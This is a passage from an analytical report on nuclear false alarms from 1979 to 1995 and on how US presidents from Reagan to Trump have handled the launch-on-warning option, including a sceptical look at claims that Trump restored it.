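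The press reported that a 46-cent chip had caused the false alarms, which was probably right but never fully proved. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again. Podvig points out that a circuit inserting twos does not fully explain why a screen would show six missiles or 9,000. GAO attributed the failure to software that did not check outgoing messages properly. NORAD changed the format of the filler messages and installed a screen that showed what it was transmitting. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

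The most famous story about these alarms probably also dates from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the calls on 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better. The alarm that night came at the hour Gates describes, the numbers resemble the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's screen, and Odom later wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call, which he described as "eerie". Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had said, so the details may have shifted. If they are roughly right, news of the alarm reached the White House before the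 duty officers' doubts about it did.

### September 1983: five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received the report. The computer then reported four more Minuteman launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software mistook for the flames of rocket engines. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress how tense the period was, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

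Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the warning showed only five missiles, and an American first strike meant to cripple the Soviet Union would have used far more. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The radars could not have detected a real attack until the missiles rose above the horizon some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. When the radars still detected nothing after that time, this confirmed that the alarm was false.

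Petrov sat several levels below anyone who could order a strike, and the alarm passed automatically to higher centres, where other officers would have had to assess it. Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, they would most likely have given only a preliminary order and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which is the middle kind of strike in the Russian terminology. Popular accounts therefore overstate his role when they make him the last barrier before a nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022), for instance, describes the word "LAUNCH" on the screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. Still, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, judged whether an attack was real, so Petrov needed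 courage to tell his superiors that the computers were wrong.

### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger and flew higher than earlier rockets from the site. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile fired by an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Moscow weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

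This is the only one of the four alarms known to have reached a head of state. It activated the briefcase through which Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time. After several minutes, operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

The evidence is too thin to support accounts that Yeltsin was minutes away from ordering a strike. It consists mainly of his own remark and what Russian officers later told journalists. Activating the briefcase connects a president to the military leadership but does not order a strike. Russia did not see a mass launch from American territory, but its officers had reason to take even a single missile seriously, because one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack. In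 this alarm, unlike the other three, Russia correctly detected a real rocket but mistook its purpose.

### How rare serious alarms were

American warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of a missile attack from 1977 to 1984, about 2,600 a year, but hardly any caused alarm. Many occurred when infrared satellites picked up natural sources of heat and light, and officers dismissed most of these in a routine call.

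Hart and Goldwater counted the calls for an eighteen-month period:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than 4 percent of the display conferences concerned a possible threat. Two of the four threat assessment conferences were those of 9 November and 3 June. The third was in October 1979, after a coastal radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. That alarm woke Odom, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The fourth, in March 1980, followed a Soviet training exercise in which one of four submarine missiles seemed for a while to be heading towards the United States. GAO lists a fifth for 6 June 1980, but Pentagon and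 NORAD records show only a display conference that day.

These statistics are a poor guide to the most dangerous kind of error, computer and communications faults, which caused the two worst American alarms. Every routine conference in the table began with something a sensor had really picked up, or with a change to the sensors themselves. NORAD kept no record of computer and communications faults before June 1980, but its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

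Some computer errors were easy to spot. In June 1978, a fault at one radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*). The radar was among the last in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have reported a real attack first. False events were still occurring after the repairs of 1980, according to GAO's 1985 testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

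### What a second sensor adds

Officers dismissed thousands of alarms because a single alarm is weak evidence of something as rare as a nuclear attack. Simple arithmetic can show why, but only with illustrative figures, because the real error rates are secret and nobody can measure the chance of an attack.

Suppose that on any given occasion the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is no attack. When one sensor raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

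(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent.

In 100 million such occasions there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so even with a sensor this accurate, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

A second sensor that works independently of the first would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks, but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. About 91 percent of the roughly 1,080 alarms from both sensors would then be real.

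The chance of an attack rises from 1 percent to 91 percent only if the two sensors' errors are independent, which dual phenomenology is meant to ensure. Suppose that one in every hundred false alarms came from a fault that affected both sensors, such as a shared computer. There would then be about 1,100 false double alarms instead of 100, and a double alarm would mean an attack only 47 percent of the time. If the second report merely repeated the first, the chance would stay at 1 percent. The same problem would arise if one AI program interpreted the data from both sensors.

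| What officers know | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, no information yet from the second sensor | 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% |
| Two alarms, when 1 in 100 false alarms has a shared cause | 47% |
| One alarm, and the second sensor sees nothing when it should | 0.01% |
| One alarm, when the prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The fourth row of the table is close to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when the screens showed an attack but working satellites and radars showed none. By these figures, the chance of a real attack in that situation is 1 in 10,000. In November 1979 one computer fed the screens at several command posts, so the attack they all showed counted as a single alarm, though it might have looked like confirmation. The last row shows how a crisis could change the odds. If officers already thought an attack was a hundred times likelier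 than usual, an identical alarm would leave them with an even chance that it was real.

### Does the record reassure?

In 1979, Brown told Carter that the November alarm offered "considerable reassurance". After the June 1980 incidents, he wrote that they had further weakened his confidence in the computer system, though not in the people. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes and that there was no chance of an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to war. A commentary published on the defence website Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss "appear to be greatly exaggerated".

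The United States did not nearly launch in 1979 or 1980. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, and SAC's precautions were many steps short of a strike. The documents do not support the claim made at the time by Tass, the Soviet news agency, that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, as reported by The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper.

But the record does not show that the checks would catch every error. In both American cases the fault was in equipment that processed or passed on the sensors' reports, so officers could find it by looking at the sensors directly. Petrov had no such check in the first minutes, because the sensor itself was wrong. There have also been too few alarms for their safe endings to prove much. Even if each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a one in ten chance of a launch, which is surely far too high,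 there would still have been about a two in three chance that all four ended safely.

Podvig has a lower opinion than the senators of the human part of the system. Officers had sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers and kept working through their checklists. No checklist let them say that they did not trust the machine. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", but it did not say how close.

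Timing also helped prevent a launch. Wright argues that officers doubted the November 1979 warning from the start partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm; the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came the following month. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that things might have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm. The sensors would then have detected real launches. But relations were bad in June 1980 and worse in September 1983, and people still judged the alarms correctly, so luck is only part of the explanation. Still, none of these alarms came during a direct military confrontation.

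One side's precautions could also alarm the other. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American crews starting their engines and raise their own alert. An unnamed official could not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do". Making officers more sceptical of warnings reduces this danger but increases the risk that they will ignore a real one. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might have that effect, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the confused command posts of 3 June could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

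### Putting people in the president's chair

Duty officers stopped all the American alarms before a president had to decide anything, so the alarms give no evidence of how a president would behave. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute tried to find out with a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, named after the card that carries the president's codes.

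Riles describes a virtual reality simulation in which a participant puts on a headset and is sworn in as president, then learns of an incoming nuclear strike. According to *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino 2022), an officer leads the participant to a secure facility, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation in a Washington hotel. In *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger 2021), he describes being given three strike options on sheets of paper. The most moderate would kill at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. Borger found it hard to concentrate on the details because advisers were shouting from the screens and through an earpiece.

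Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with two groups, Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. The Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project, says the two researchers wanted to learn which retaliatory options people consider valid, and what information and advice influence them. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. The researchers interviewed participants afterwards, and *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) includes transcripts of the interviews and of what people did in the simulation.

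The main conclusion of *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) is that its results "call into question" whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide rationally. American policy assumes that a president will weigh the costs, benefits and consequences of each response. Launch on warning depends on that assumption more than riding out an attack does, because it leaves so little time to correct a bad first judgement.

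The study cannot show how likely a real president would be to launch. Its participants are students and policy staff who know that nobody will die. Real stakes might make a person more cautious or make clear thinking even harder. The simulation also starts after duty officers have checked the warning and it has reached the president. A false warning that got that far would have passed every check that stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the president would have good reason to believe it.

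## Presidents disown reliance but keep the option, 1981 to 2024

In 1981 Ronald Reagan told planners not to rely on launch on warning, and he described this as existing policy. Joe Biden's Pentagon said much the same in 2022, but kept the ability to launch on warning. These documents contradict popular accounts, which hold that American policy was to launch on warning until Barack Obama and Biden abandoned it.

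Administrations are hard to compare because they did not all publish the same kind of document. Employment guidance is secret, so outsiders know it from official summaries, interviews and the occasional declassified text. Posture reviews are mostly public, but officials write them knowing that adversaries and allies will read them. A gap in the public record may mean only that the government has not released the relevant text.

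### Reagan's secret instruction

Reagan's 1981 directive, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, replaced the one Carter signed in July 1980. Reagan wrote that it "will remain our policy" not to rely on launching nuclear forces "in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a Soviet missile attack. In the same sentence he insisted on leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond".

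The word "irrevocable" applies to missiles but not to bombers, which can turn back. Reagan's next sentence ordered the military to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, much as Eisenhower had in 1958. The word "remain" shows that non-reliance predated Reagan's presidency. Harold Brown's targeting study had warned in 1978 against relying on launch under attack, and Carter's directive had treated launch on warning as outside American policy.

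Reagan left the option in the war plan. The National Security Archive reads the directive as appearing to forbid launching ICBMs on warning without ruling out launch under attack. This is puzzling, because the Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as a launch before the first impact. The directive is consistent if "not to rely on" meant that a president could have the option as long as the country's ability to retaliate did not depend on using it. Planners evidently read it that way, because they enlarged the option during the 1980s.

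Non-reliance had practical consequences. Reagan told the Pentagon to build forces and communications that could survive an attack and keep working afterwards. He also wanted a larger Secure Reserve Force of weapons that the United States would hold back for a long period and still be able to fire. Such a reserve would have been less useful to a government that planned to launch all its silo-based missiles at the first warning.

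The same directive, however, gave commanders a reason to want to launch quickly. Soviet nuclear forces came first on its list of targets, and striking a missile silo achieves little once its missile has been launched.

Because the directive was top secret, only American planners learned that they were not to rely on launch on warning. Soviet planners were meant to remain uncertain, which was close to what Kissinger and the RAND analysts had recommended in 1975. Non-reliance therefore began as an internal rule for building and planning forces and was not intended to reassure the public.

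The next president, George H. W. Bush, made the biggest cut in alert status. In September 1991 he took the strategic bombers off alert, along with the ICBMs that the United States was due to retire under START, the new arms treaty with Moscow. The rest of the Minuteman force stayed ready to launch.

### Clinton and the question of detonations

Bill Clinton's first directive on nuclear posture, *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-30* (1994), does not mention launch on warning. In it, Clinton approved a force of up to 500 Minuteman missiles and told the Pentagon to continue making "adjustments to post-Cold War alert and operational requirements". He also ordered coded locks or similar controls on every American nuclear weapon system, including submarines, by 1997. These controls stop a crew from firing without authority, but they don't prevent a launch if the president gives a valid order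 because of a false report.

The more important directive came in November 1997, and arms control prompted it. Robert Bell, the senior defence policy official on the National Security Council staff, explained how in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine*. Early that year the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Shalikashvili, had told Clinton that the United States could not cut its deployed warheads to between 2,000 and 2,500 and still carry out Reagan's guidelines, which called for the ability to fight and win a long nuclear war. Clinton dropped that requirement.

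The directive's text is still secret. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance*, Clinton continued the policy of not relying on launch on warning but would "maintain the capability to respond promptly to any attack" to complicate an adversary's calculations. This repeated Reagan's policy in milder terms.

When The Washington Post reported on the directive in December, Bell objected to press accounts that it "still allows" launch on warning. He told the Arms Control Association that policy on this point had not changed, that "we do not, not rely on it", and that the forces had to be able to absorb a nuclear strike and retaliate with what was left. He said the United States had always had the "technical capability" to launch on warning but had chosen not to adopt it as a policy. He went further than the summary, saying that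 the policy was to "confirm that we are under nuclear attack with actual detonations before retaliating".

If that was the policy, a president would have had to ride out at least the beginning of any attack. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Since 1979 the war plan had contained an option to launch before the first impact, and General Butler, who had headed the strategic forces only a few years earlier, recalled procedures that strongly favoured using it. The summary's phrase "respond promptly" could mean a launch before or after the first explosion. Early in 1998 the Federation of American Scientists (1998) contradicted Bell, describing an "anachronistic U.S. policy requirement" for launch on warning. It asked Clinton to declassify documents that would show what it was like for a president to decide within ten minutes whether to fire.

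"Requirement" is too strong, because it implies that the United States relied on launching early, which every official text denies. Bell's sentence is probably too strong as well. Bell was most likely describing what the administration expected a president to do, while the war plan set out the president's options. Nobody outside government can settle the matter without the directive itself.

Bell debated the directive with Bruce Blair on American television in January 1998, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *Interview on US Nuclear Presidential Policy Directive* (1998) reprints extracts. Blair granted that dropping the goal of winning a nuclear war was a real change in rhetoric, but said "none of this rhetoric really changes the operational situation on the ground". Both the United States and Russia still had thousands of weapons ready for immediate launch. Blair thought the United States threatened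 Russia's strategic forces more in 1998 than in the 1980s, because the balance had become so lopsided.

Bell denied that the missiles were in a "hair-trigger posture" and argued that the best way to take a weapon off alert was to destroy it, which the arms treaties were doing. Blair replied that the treaties would take a decade or more. He also said the directive was meant to deter a deliberate Russian attack, which he thought very unlikely, when the pressing risk was an accidental or mistaken launch by a Russian force whose controls were decaying. Bell answered that the head of STRATCOM had just visited a Russian missile base and come back confident in its security. The base's security was relevant to theft and unauthorised launches, but had little bearing on whether leaders in either country might believe a false warning.

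### George W. Bush calls quick launch a relic

As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush criticised the posture more sharply than any sitting president has. According to the National Security Archive, he wanted to take "as many weapons as possible" off high alert and called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". He said that keeping so many weapons ready might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch.

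In office, Bush ordered a broad review of strategic forces, which the Pentagon sent to Congress in December 2001. The review proposed adding missile defences and advanced conventional weapons to the nuclear force, and sizing that force for a world in which Russia was no longer the enemy. But the ICBMs remained ready for quick launch. The National Security Archive suggests that Bush, and later Obama, may have left the posture alone to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because both had criticised high alert before taking office and neither lowered the ICBMs' alert level.

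Bush's campaign warning concerned accidental and unauthorised launches, not a launch that a president orders in good faith because of a false warning. Later administrations addressed Bush's concern fairly well. Missiles in their silos are normally targeted at the open ocean, so one fired by accident would land in the sea. But when a president orders an attack, the crews enter real targets before they turn their keys, so ocean targeting offers no protection if the president has been misled.

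### Obama orders a smaller role

Obama promised during his 2007 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010 kept the existing alert posture. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the missiles would remain ready to fire within minutes to counter a nuclear strike. The Nuclear Posture Review argued that lower readiness could make a crisis more dangerous, because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert.

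In June 2013 Obama issued new nuclear employment guidance, and the claim of abandonment rests mostly on this document. The Pentagon told Congress in a report that Obama had directed it to "examine further options to reduce the role" of launch under attack in American planning, "while retaining the ability to Launch Under Attack if directed". In a shorter public summary, the administration said the guidance directed the Pentagon to "examine and reduce" that role, which sounds firmer. The administration reasoned that a surprise attack capable of disarming the United States had become "exceedingly remote".

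Neither version removes the option, and the more detailed one is an order to study the matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* notes that the guidance still had to be incorporated into STRATCOM's war plan, which could take years. Outsiders have not seen the result. The less rigid conferences and broader training that Chambers and colleagues described in 2019 may be part of that result, but they changed how officials prepare a president and left the missiles as they were.

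The federation called the guidance "a mixed bag". It gave Obama credit for trying to reduce the role of launch on warning, and thought it important, if late, that the government had officially recognized that a surprise attack was improbable. It was much less happy that Obama had told the military to keep "significant counterforce capabilities", meaning the ability to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces. That mission creates the same demand for speed as Reagan's target list did. As long as planners want to hit missiles before they leave their silos, they have a use for forces that can fire at short notice, even if nobody expects a surprise attack.

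The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* judged that Obama had made "relatively small adjustments". Its title refers to Obama's 2009 Prague speech, in which he promised to end Cold War thinking. The Pentagon's own report supports that judgement, since it presented the guidance as consistent with the long-standing fundamentals of American deterrence policy.

In 2016 Obama considered a larger change on a separate question, whether to declare that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. In January 2017 Biden, then vice president, said that he and Obama believed deterring a nuclear attack, and retaliating if necessary, should be "the sole purpose of the U.S. nuclear arsenal". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* recalls the speech and notes that Biden did not adopt the idea as president.

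A sole-purpose declaration would not have ended launch on warning. A president who launches after a genuine warning is retaliating against an attack already under way, which does not break a promise never to strike first. If the warning is false, the president has started a nuclear war while believing that someone else did. People who remember that Obama nearly changed nuclear policy in 2016 may be thinking of the debate over this declaration, but even if he had made it, the missiles could have stayed on alert and launch on warning could have stayed in the war plan.

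### Trump's first term

Donald Trump's Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 openly defended the alert posture. The Pentagon rejected taking the ICBMs off alert, arguing that this would leave them vulnerable to a first strike and force the United States to rush them back to readiness in a crisis. It also denied that the missiles were on a hair trigger. Chambers and colleagues quote the review's requirement that the military be able to use its forces "as promptly as is necessary to pose credible threats".

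In 2018 the House of Representatives voted for a study of the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack. The Senate would not agree to that wording, and the two chambers settled on a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues therefore concentrated on decision time in the resulting report, but they also considered eliminating the option to use nuclear weapons promptly and recommended against it.

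Trump also revised the employment guidance. The Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress, reprinted in *Documentation* (2021), stated that the revision "reflects continuity with previous guidance" while taking account of new nuclear threats and competition between great powers. *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022) compared that report with Obama's 2013 report and found the same basic roles for nuclear weapons in both. Soofer had run nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Trump and had an interest in stressing continuity. But critics also saw little change. *Loose cannons* (Blair, January 2020) still called for removing launch on warning from the president's options, which would have been pointless if Obama had already removed it.

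### Biden states the policy in public

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* contains the clearest official statement on the subject. The Pentagon wrote that the United States could still launch its nuclear forces "under conditions of an ongoing nuclear attack", but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" to make its response credible. Its forces were "postured to withstand an initial attack".

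The Pentagon gave two reasons for confidence. The first was that its sensors could survive an attack and back each other up, so they would reliably detect and describe an incoming strike. The second was that the president would have time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios that concern policy leaders today". The Pentagon added that its safeguards prevented "misinformed" launches as well as accidental and unauthorised ones. "Misinformed" covers a launch ordered because of a false warning, but the review does not explain which safeguard would stop a misinformed president.

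The phrase "under conditions of an ongoing nuclear attack" could cover a launch after the first warheads had exploded as well as one based on sensors alone. The paragraph does not exclude the earlier launch, and Biden did not claim to have removed that option from the war plan. In June 2023 Falcone and colleagues wrote that Biden still had the launch-under-attack option, as any future president would.

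Biden also kept the ICBMs on what the Pentagon calls day-to-day alert. According to the review, reducing alert further could "undermine crisis stability", because an adversary would have more reason to attack first, or might raise its own readiness to apply pressure. The Pentagon preferred to make the silos less attractive as targets by putting only one warhead on each missile, a change Obama had ordered in 2010.

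Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos and destroys every missile. If each missile carried three warheads, the attacker would use 800 warheads to destroy 1,200. With one warhead per missile, as now, the attacker uses 800 to destroy 400. That exchange favours the defender, who also loses less by waiting to launch. But the Pentagon has kept the ability to put extra warheads back on some of the missiles, so a future president could reverse this change.

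The review promised new employment guidance, which Biden issued in 2024. The guidance is secret. In what they made public about it, officials did not announce an end to the option or a lower alert level for the ICBMs. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a later essay by Dumbacher, a former official, describes the readiness to launch promptly as consistent since the Cold War.

### The wording side by side

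The table shows what each president, or officials speaking for him, said or did about relying on launch on warning, keeping the option, and alert status. A dash means that the documents quoted above do not settle the question.

| President | Reliance | Option to launch early | Alert status of the ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1981 | "Will remain our policy" not to rely on an irrevocable launch | In the war plan, and enlarged during the 1980s | High |
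| Clinton, 1994–1997 | No reliance; forces must absorb a first strike | Kept the capability to "respond promptly" | High, but officials rejected the term "hair trigger" |
| George W. Bush, 2000–2001 | — | Called it a "vestige" as a candidate, kept it in office | Promised to lower it, left it high |
| Obama, 2010–2013 | Told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack | Kept "the ability to Launch Under Attack if directed" | Promised to lower it, left it high |
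| Trump, 2018–2020 | — | Kept; forces to be usable "as promptly as is necessary" | High; rejected de-alerting |
| Biden, 2022–2024 | "Does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" | Kept the capability | High; rejected further de-alerting |

Neither Obama nor Biden abandoned launch on warning. Both kept the option available to the president and left the ICBMs on alert. The United States had declared a policy of not relying on launch on warning by 1981 at the latest, so that policy did not begin with either of them.

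Obama and Biden each made a smaller change. Obama gave the first publicly known presidential order to look for ways to reduce the option's role in the war plan. Biden's Pentagon stated plainly in a formal public review that the United States does not rely on the option. Reagan had kept that policy secret, and Clinton's officials had explained it in summaries and interviews. A headline writer could easily turn "reduce the role" or "does not rely" into "abandoned". The mistake matters because reports of a restoration since 2025 depend on the idea that an earlier president gave up the posture, and none did.

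### Why nobody removed the option

For more than forty years, officials of both parties have defended the option in much the same way, arguing that the chance of an early launch helps deter an attack on the silos. The Congressional Research Service traces the short timelines to the Cold War belief that the United States had to be able to answer even a massive attack that came with little warning. Reagan wanted Soviet planners to feel "strong uncertainty", and Clinton's summary referred to complicating an adversary's calculations. By 2013 Obama's officials considered the chance of a disarming attack exceedingly remote, but they still wanted to keep the ability to launch early.

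Chambers and colleagues set out the fullest version of the case in 2019, describing three circumstances in which a president might benefit from being able to use nuclear weapons quickly. First, an adversary might already have used a few in a regional war, and the United States might want to respond before the adversary used more. Second, an adversary might be about to fire, and the United States might want to destroy some of its weapons first. Third, American missiles, or the network used to command them, might be about to come under attack.

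Only the last of these is launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues regard the regional war as the most likely of the three, and in that war a president would probably have hours or days to respond. The study therefore supports forces that can respond within a day more strongly than silo missiles that can launch within minutes. A country could give up launching on warning and still keep most of the benefits on the list.

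Chambers and colleagues answer that removing the option would also send a message. A president would not have it in an extreme situation, and adversaries and allies would know that. They accept that deciding under severe time pressure raises the risk of miscalculation, but they would rather lower that risk by preparing advisers better and making the forces and communications harder to destroy. Whether keeping the option is worth the risk depends on how much the prospect of hitting empty silos deters a potential attacker, given that American submarines would survive in any case. The official documents contain no attempt to measure that effect.

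Politics probably played a part too. A president who removed the option would be taking on the Pentagon and many members of Congress over a change the public would never see, and would get the blame if anything went wrong. Non-reliance is politically easier because it lets a president say that the United States can wait out an attack, while leaving military commanders with everything they had before.

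### A real change or only words

Those who believe that the United States does not rely on launch on warning point to how this policy has shaped its forces. A country that relied on launching on warning could neglect the forces and command systems meant to survive an attack, but the United States has paid for decades to keep submarines at sea and command aircraft ready to fly. Bell made this argument in 1998, when he said that the force had to be robust enough to absorb a first strike. The Arms Control Association's *One Step Forward* welcomed Clinton's directive as "a major step forward from Cold War thinking", mainly because a force designed only to deter could be much smaller than one meant to win a war. According to Dumbacher, defenders of the current posture also argue that no rule obliges a president to launch when sensors indicate incoming missiles.

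Sceptics see little difference in what would happen in the first half-hour of an attack. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons* that after the Cold War the United States "did little to alter the basic tenets" of its nuclear strategy. The National Security Archive, drawing on declassified records, wrote in 2019 that successive administrations had kept a prompt-launch approach. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists called Biden's review "a failure" that did almost nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to Common Dreams' *Failure Critics Rebuke Biden Nuclear Posture Review Update* (2022). Young made the criticism in March 2022, months before the Pentagon published the full text, but the text gave him little reason to change his mind about alert status.

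Falcone and colleagues object that merely having the option limits a president's freedom, because the president will have to answer even for a decision not to launch. Without the option, a warning would still cause alarm and preparations, but the president would not have to decide whether to launch the missiles before the first explosion. Blair similarly wrote in a 2018 article for the Arms Control Association that a president could become "hostage to the protocol itself".

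Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. Non-reliance is a claim that the United States could still retaliate if the president waited. That is true as long as the submarines survive and orders can reach them, and it took considerable money and planning to make it true. Whether a president would wait depends on the briefing, the advisers, the time available and who the president is, and a posture review has limited influence over any of them. A president who knew the policy well might find it easier to resist pressure to launch than one who first heard about it during the alarm.

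Biden's review also promised time for full deliberation only in the most plausible scenarios. A massive surprise attack is presumably not one of them, since officials had been calling it extremely unlikely for years. But a false warning of such an attack could occur even if no one had planned one, and it would leave the president as few minutes to decide as a real attack would.

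## The reported restoration under Trump, 2025 to 2026

No public evidence shows that Donald Trump has restored launch on warning since returning to office in 2025. The claim that he has done so has no identifiable author or date, and no known official document or established news report supports it. Restoring the posture would also require an earlier president to have given it up, and none did. The Pentagon has reviewed its nuclear strategy, largely in secret, and announced that it wants the president to have more options in a regional nuclear war. Those options have little to do with launching missiles because sensors report an attack, although a hurried reader could confuse the two.

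### How the claim could have arisen

With no source to examine, one can only guess where the claim came from. It may have come from confusing China with the United States. In April 2026 Gebara, an Air Force general, warned a House subcommittee about China's "policy shift toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture" (Gebara, 2026). A summary of the testimony that left out China would have made the shift look like American policy.

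The claim that Trump restored the posture may also come from a misreading of Dumbacher, who wrote in 2025 that American policy still rested on "launch on warning". A reader who wrongly believed that Biden had ended the posture in 2022 might conclude that Trump had brought it back, but Dumbacher dates it to the Cold War. Dumbacher's essay also noted that Trump could repeat or change Biden's approach in the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main public statement of military priorities. The strategy appeared in January 2026. *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called it relatively light on detail about nuclear posture.

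Headlines may have helped too. The title of Klippenstein (2026), *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, seems to suggest a faster launch, but the article is about a wider choice of weapons and strikes. Cirincione (2026), in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, warned of secret plans that would make nuclear war far more likely. Launch on warning is a form of retaliation, so it differs from the new ways to start a war in that title.

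Officials also talk about readiness in terms that sound like a change of posture. In the U.S. Department of War's 2026 transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Speaks to Personnel at U.S. Strategic Command*, Hegseth told STRATCOM staff that the country could use their forces "at the president's direction, at any time", which was equally true under Biden, Obama and Reagan. He also said their work "maximizes the decision space" of the president. That phrase appears to mean the president's range of choices, but it could easily be mistaken for the time available to decide.

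### A review that the public will not see

On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there would be no new Nuclear Posture Review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), Colby considered the 2018 review from Trump's first term sufficient. That review defended keeping the ICBMs on alert, so his endorsement suggests that the alert policy will continue. It does not establish whether the United States now relies on launching under attack. The latest known official statement on that, Biden's from 2022, is that it does not.

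Two weeks later Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reported that Colby's office and STRATCOM would run the review and judge whether the planned forces were large enough to deter Russia and China at once, and whether the military needed more theatre weapons, which are for use within one region. Kadlec said the work on theatre options would focus on existing warheads, aircraft, ships and missiles.

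In May, five former defence officials who had served presidents of both parties called this a "close hold mini review". Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Review*, were not surprised by it, because several of them had recommended such a review and every administration since the start of the atomic age had held one.

NBC News published the first detailed account of the review's direction on 5 August. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), NBC reported that the review would put more weight on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields, and less on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces. NBC expected the tactical weapons to matter most in a regional war with China or Russia.

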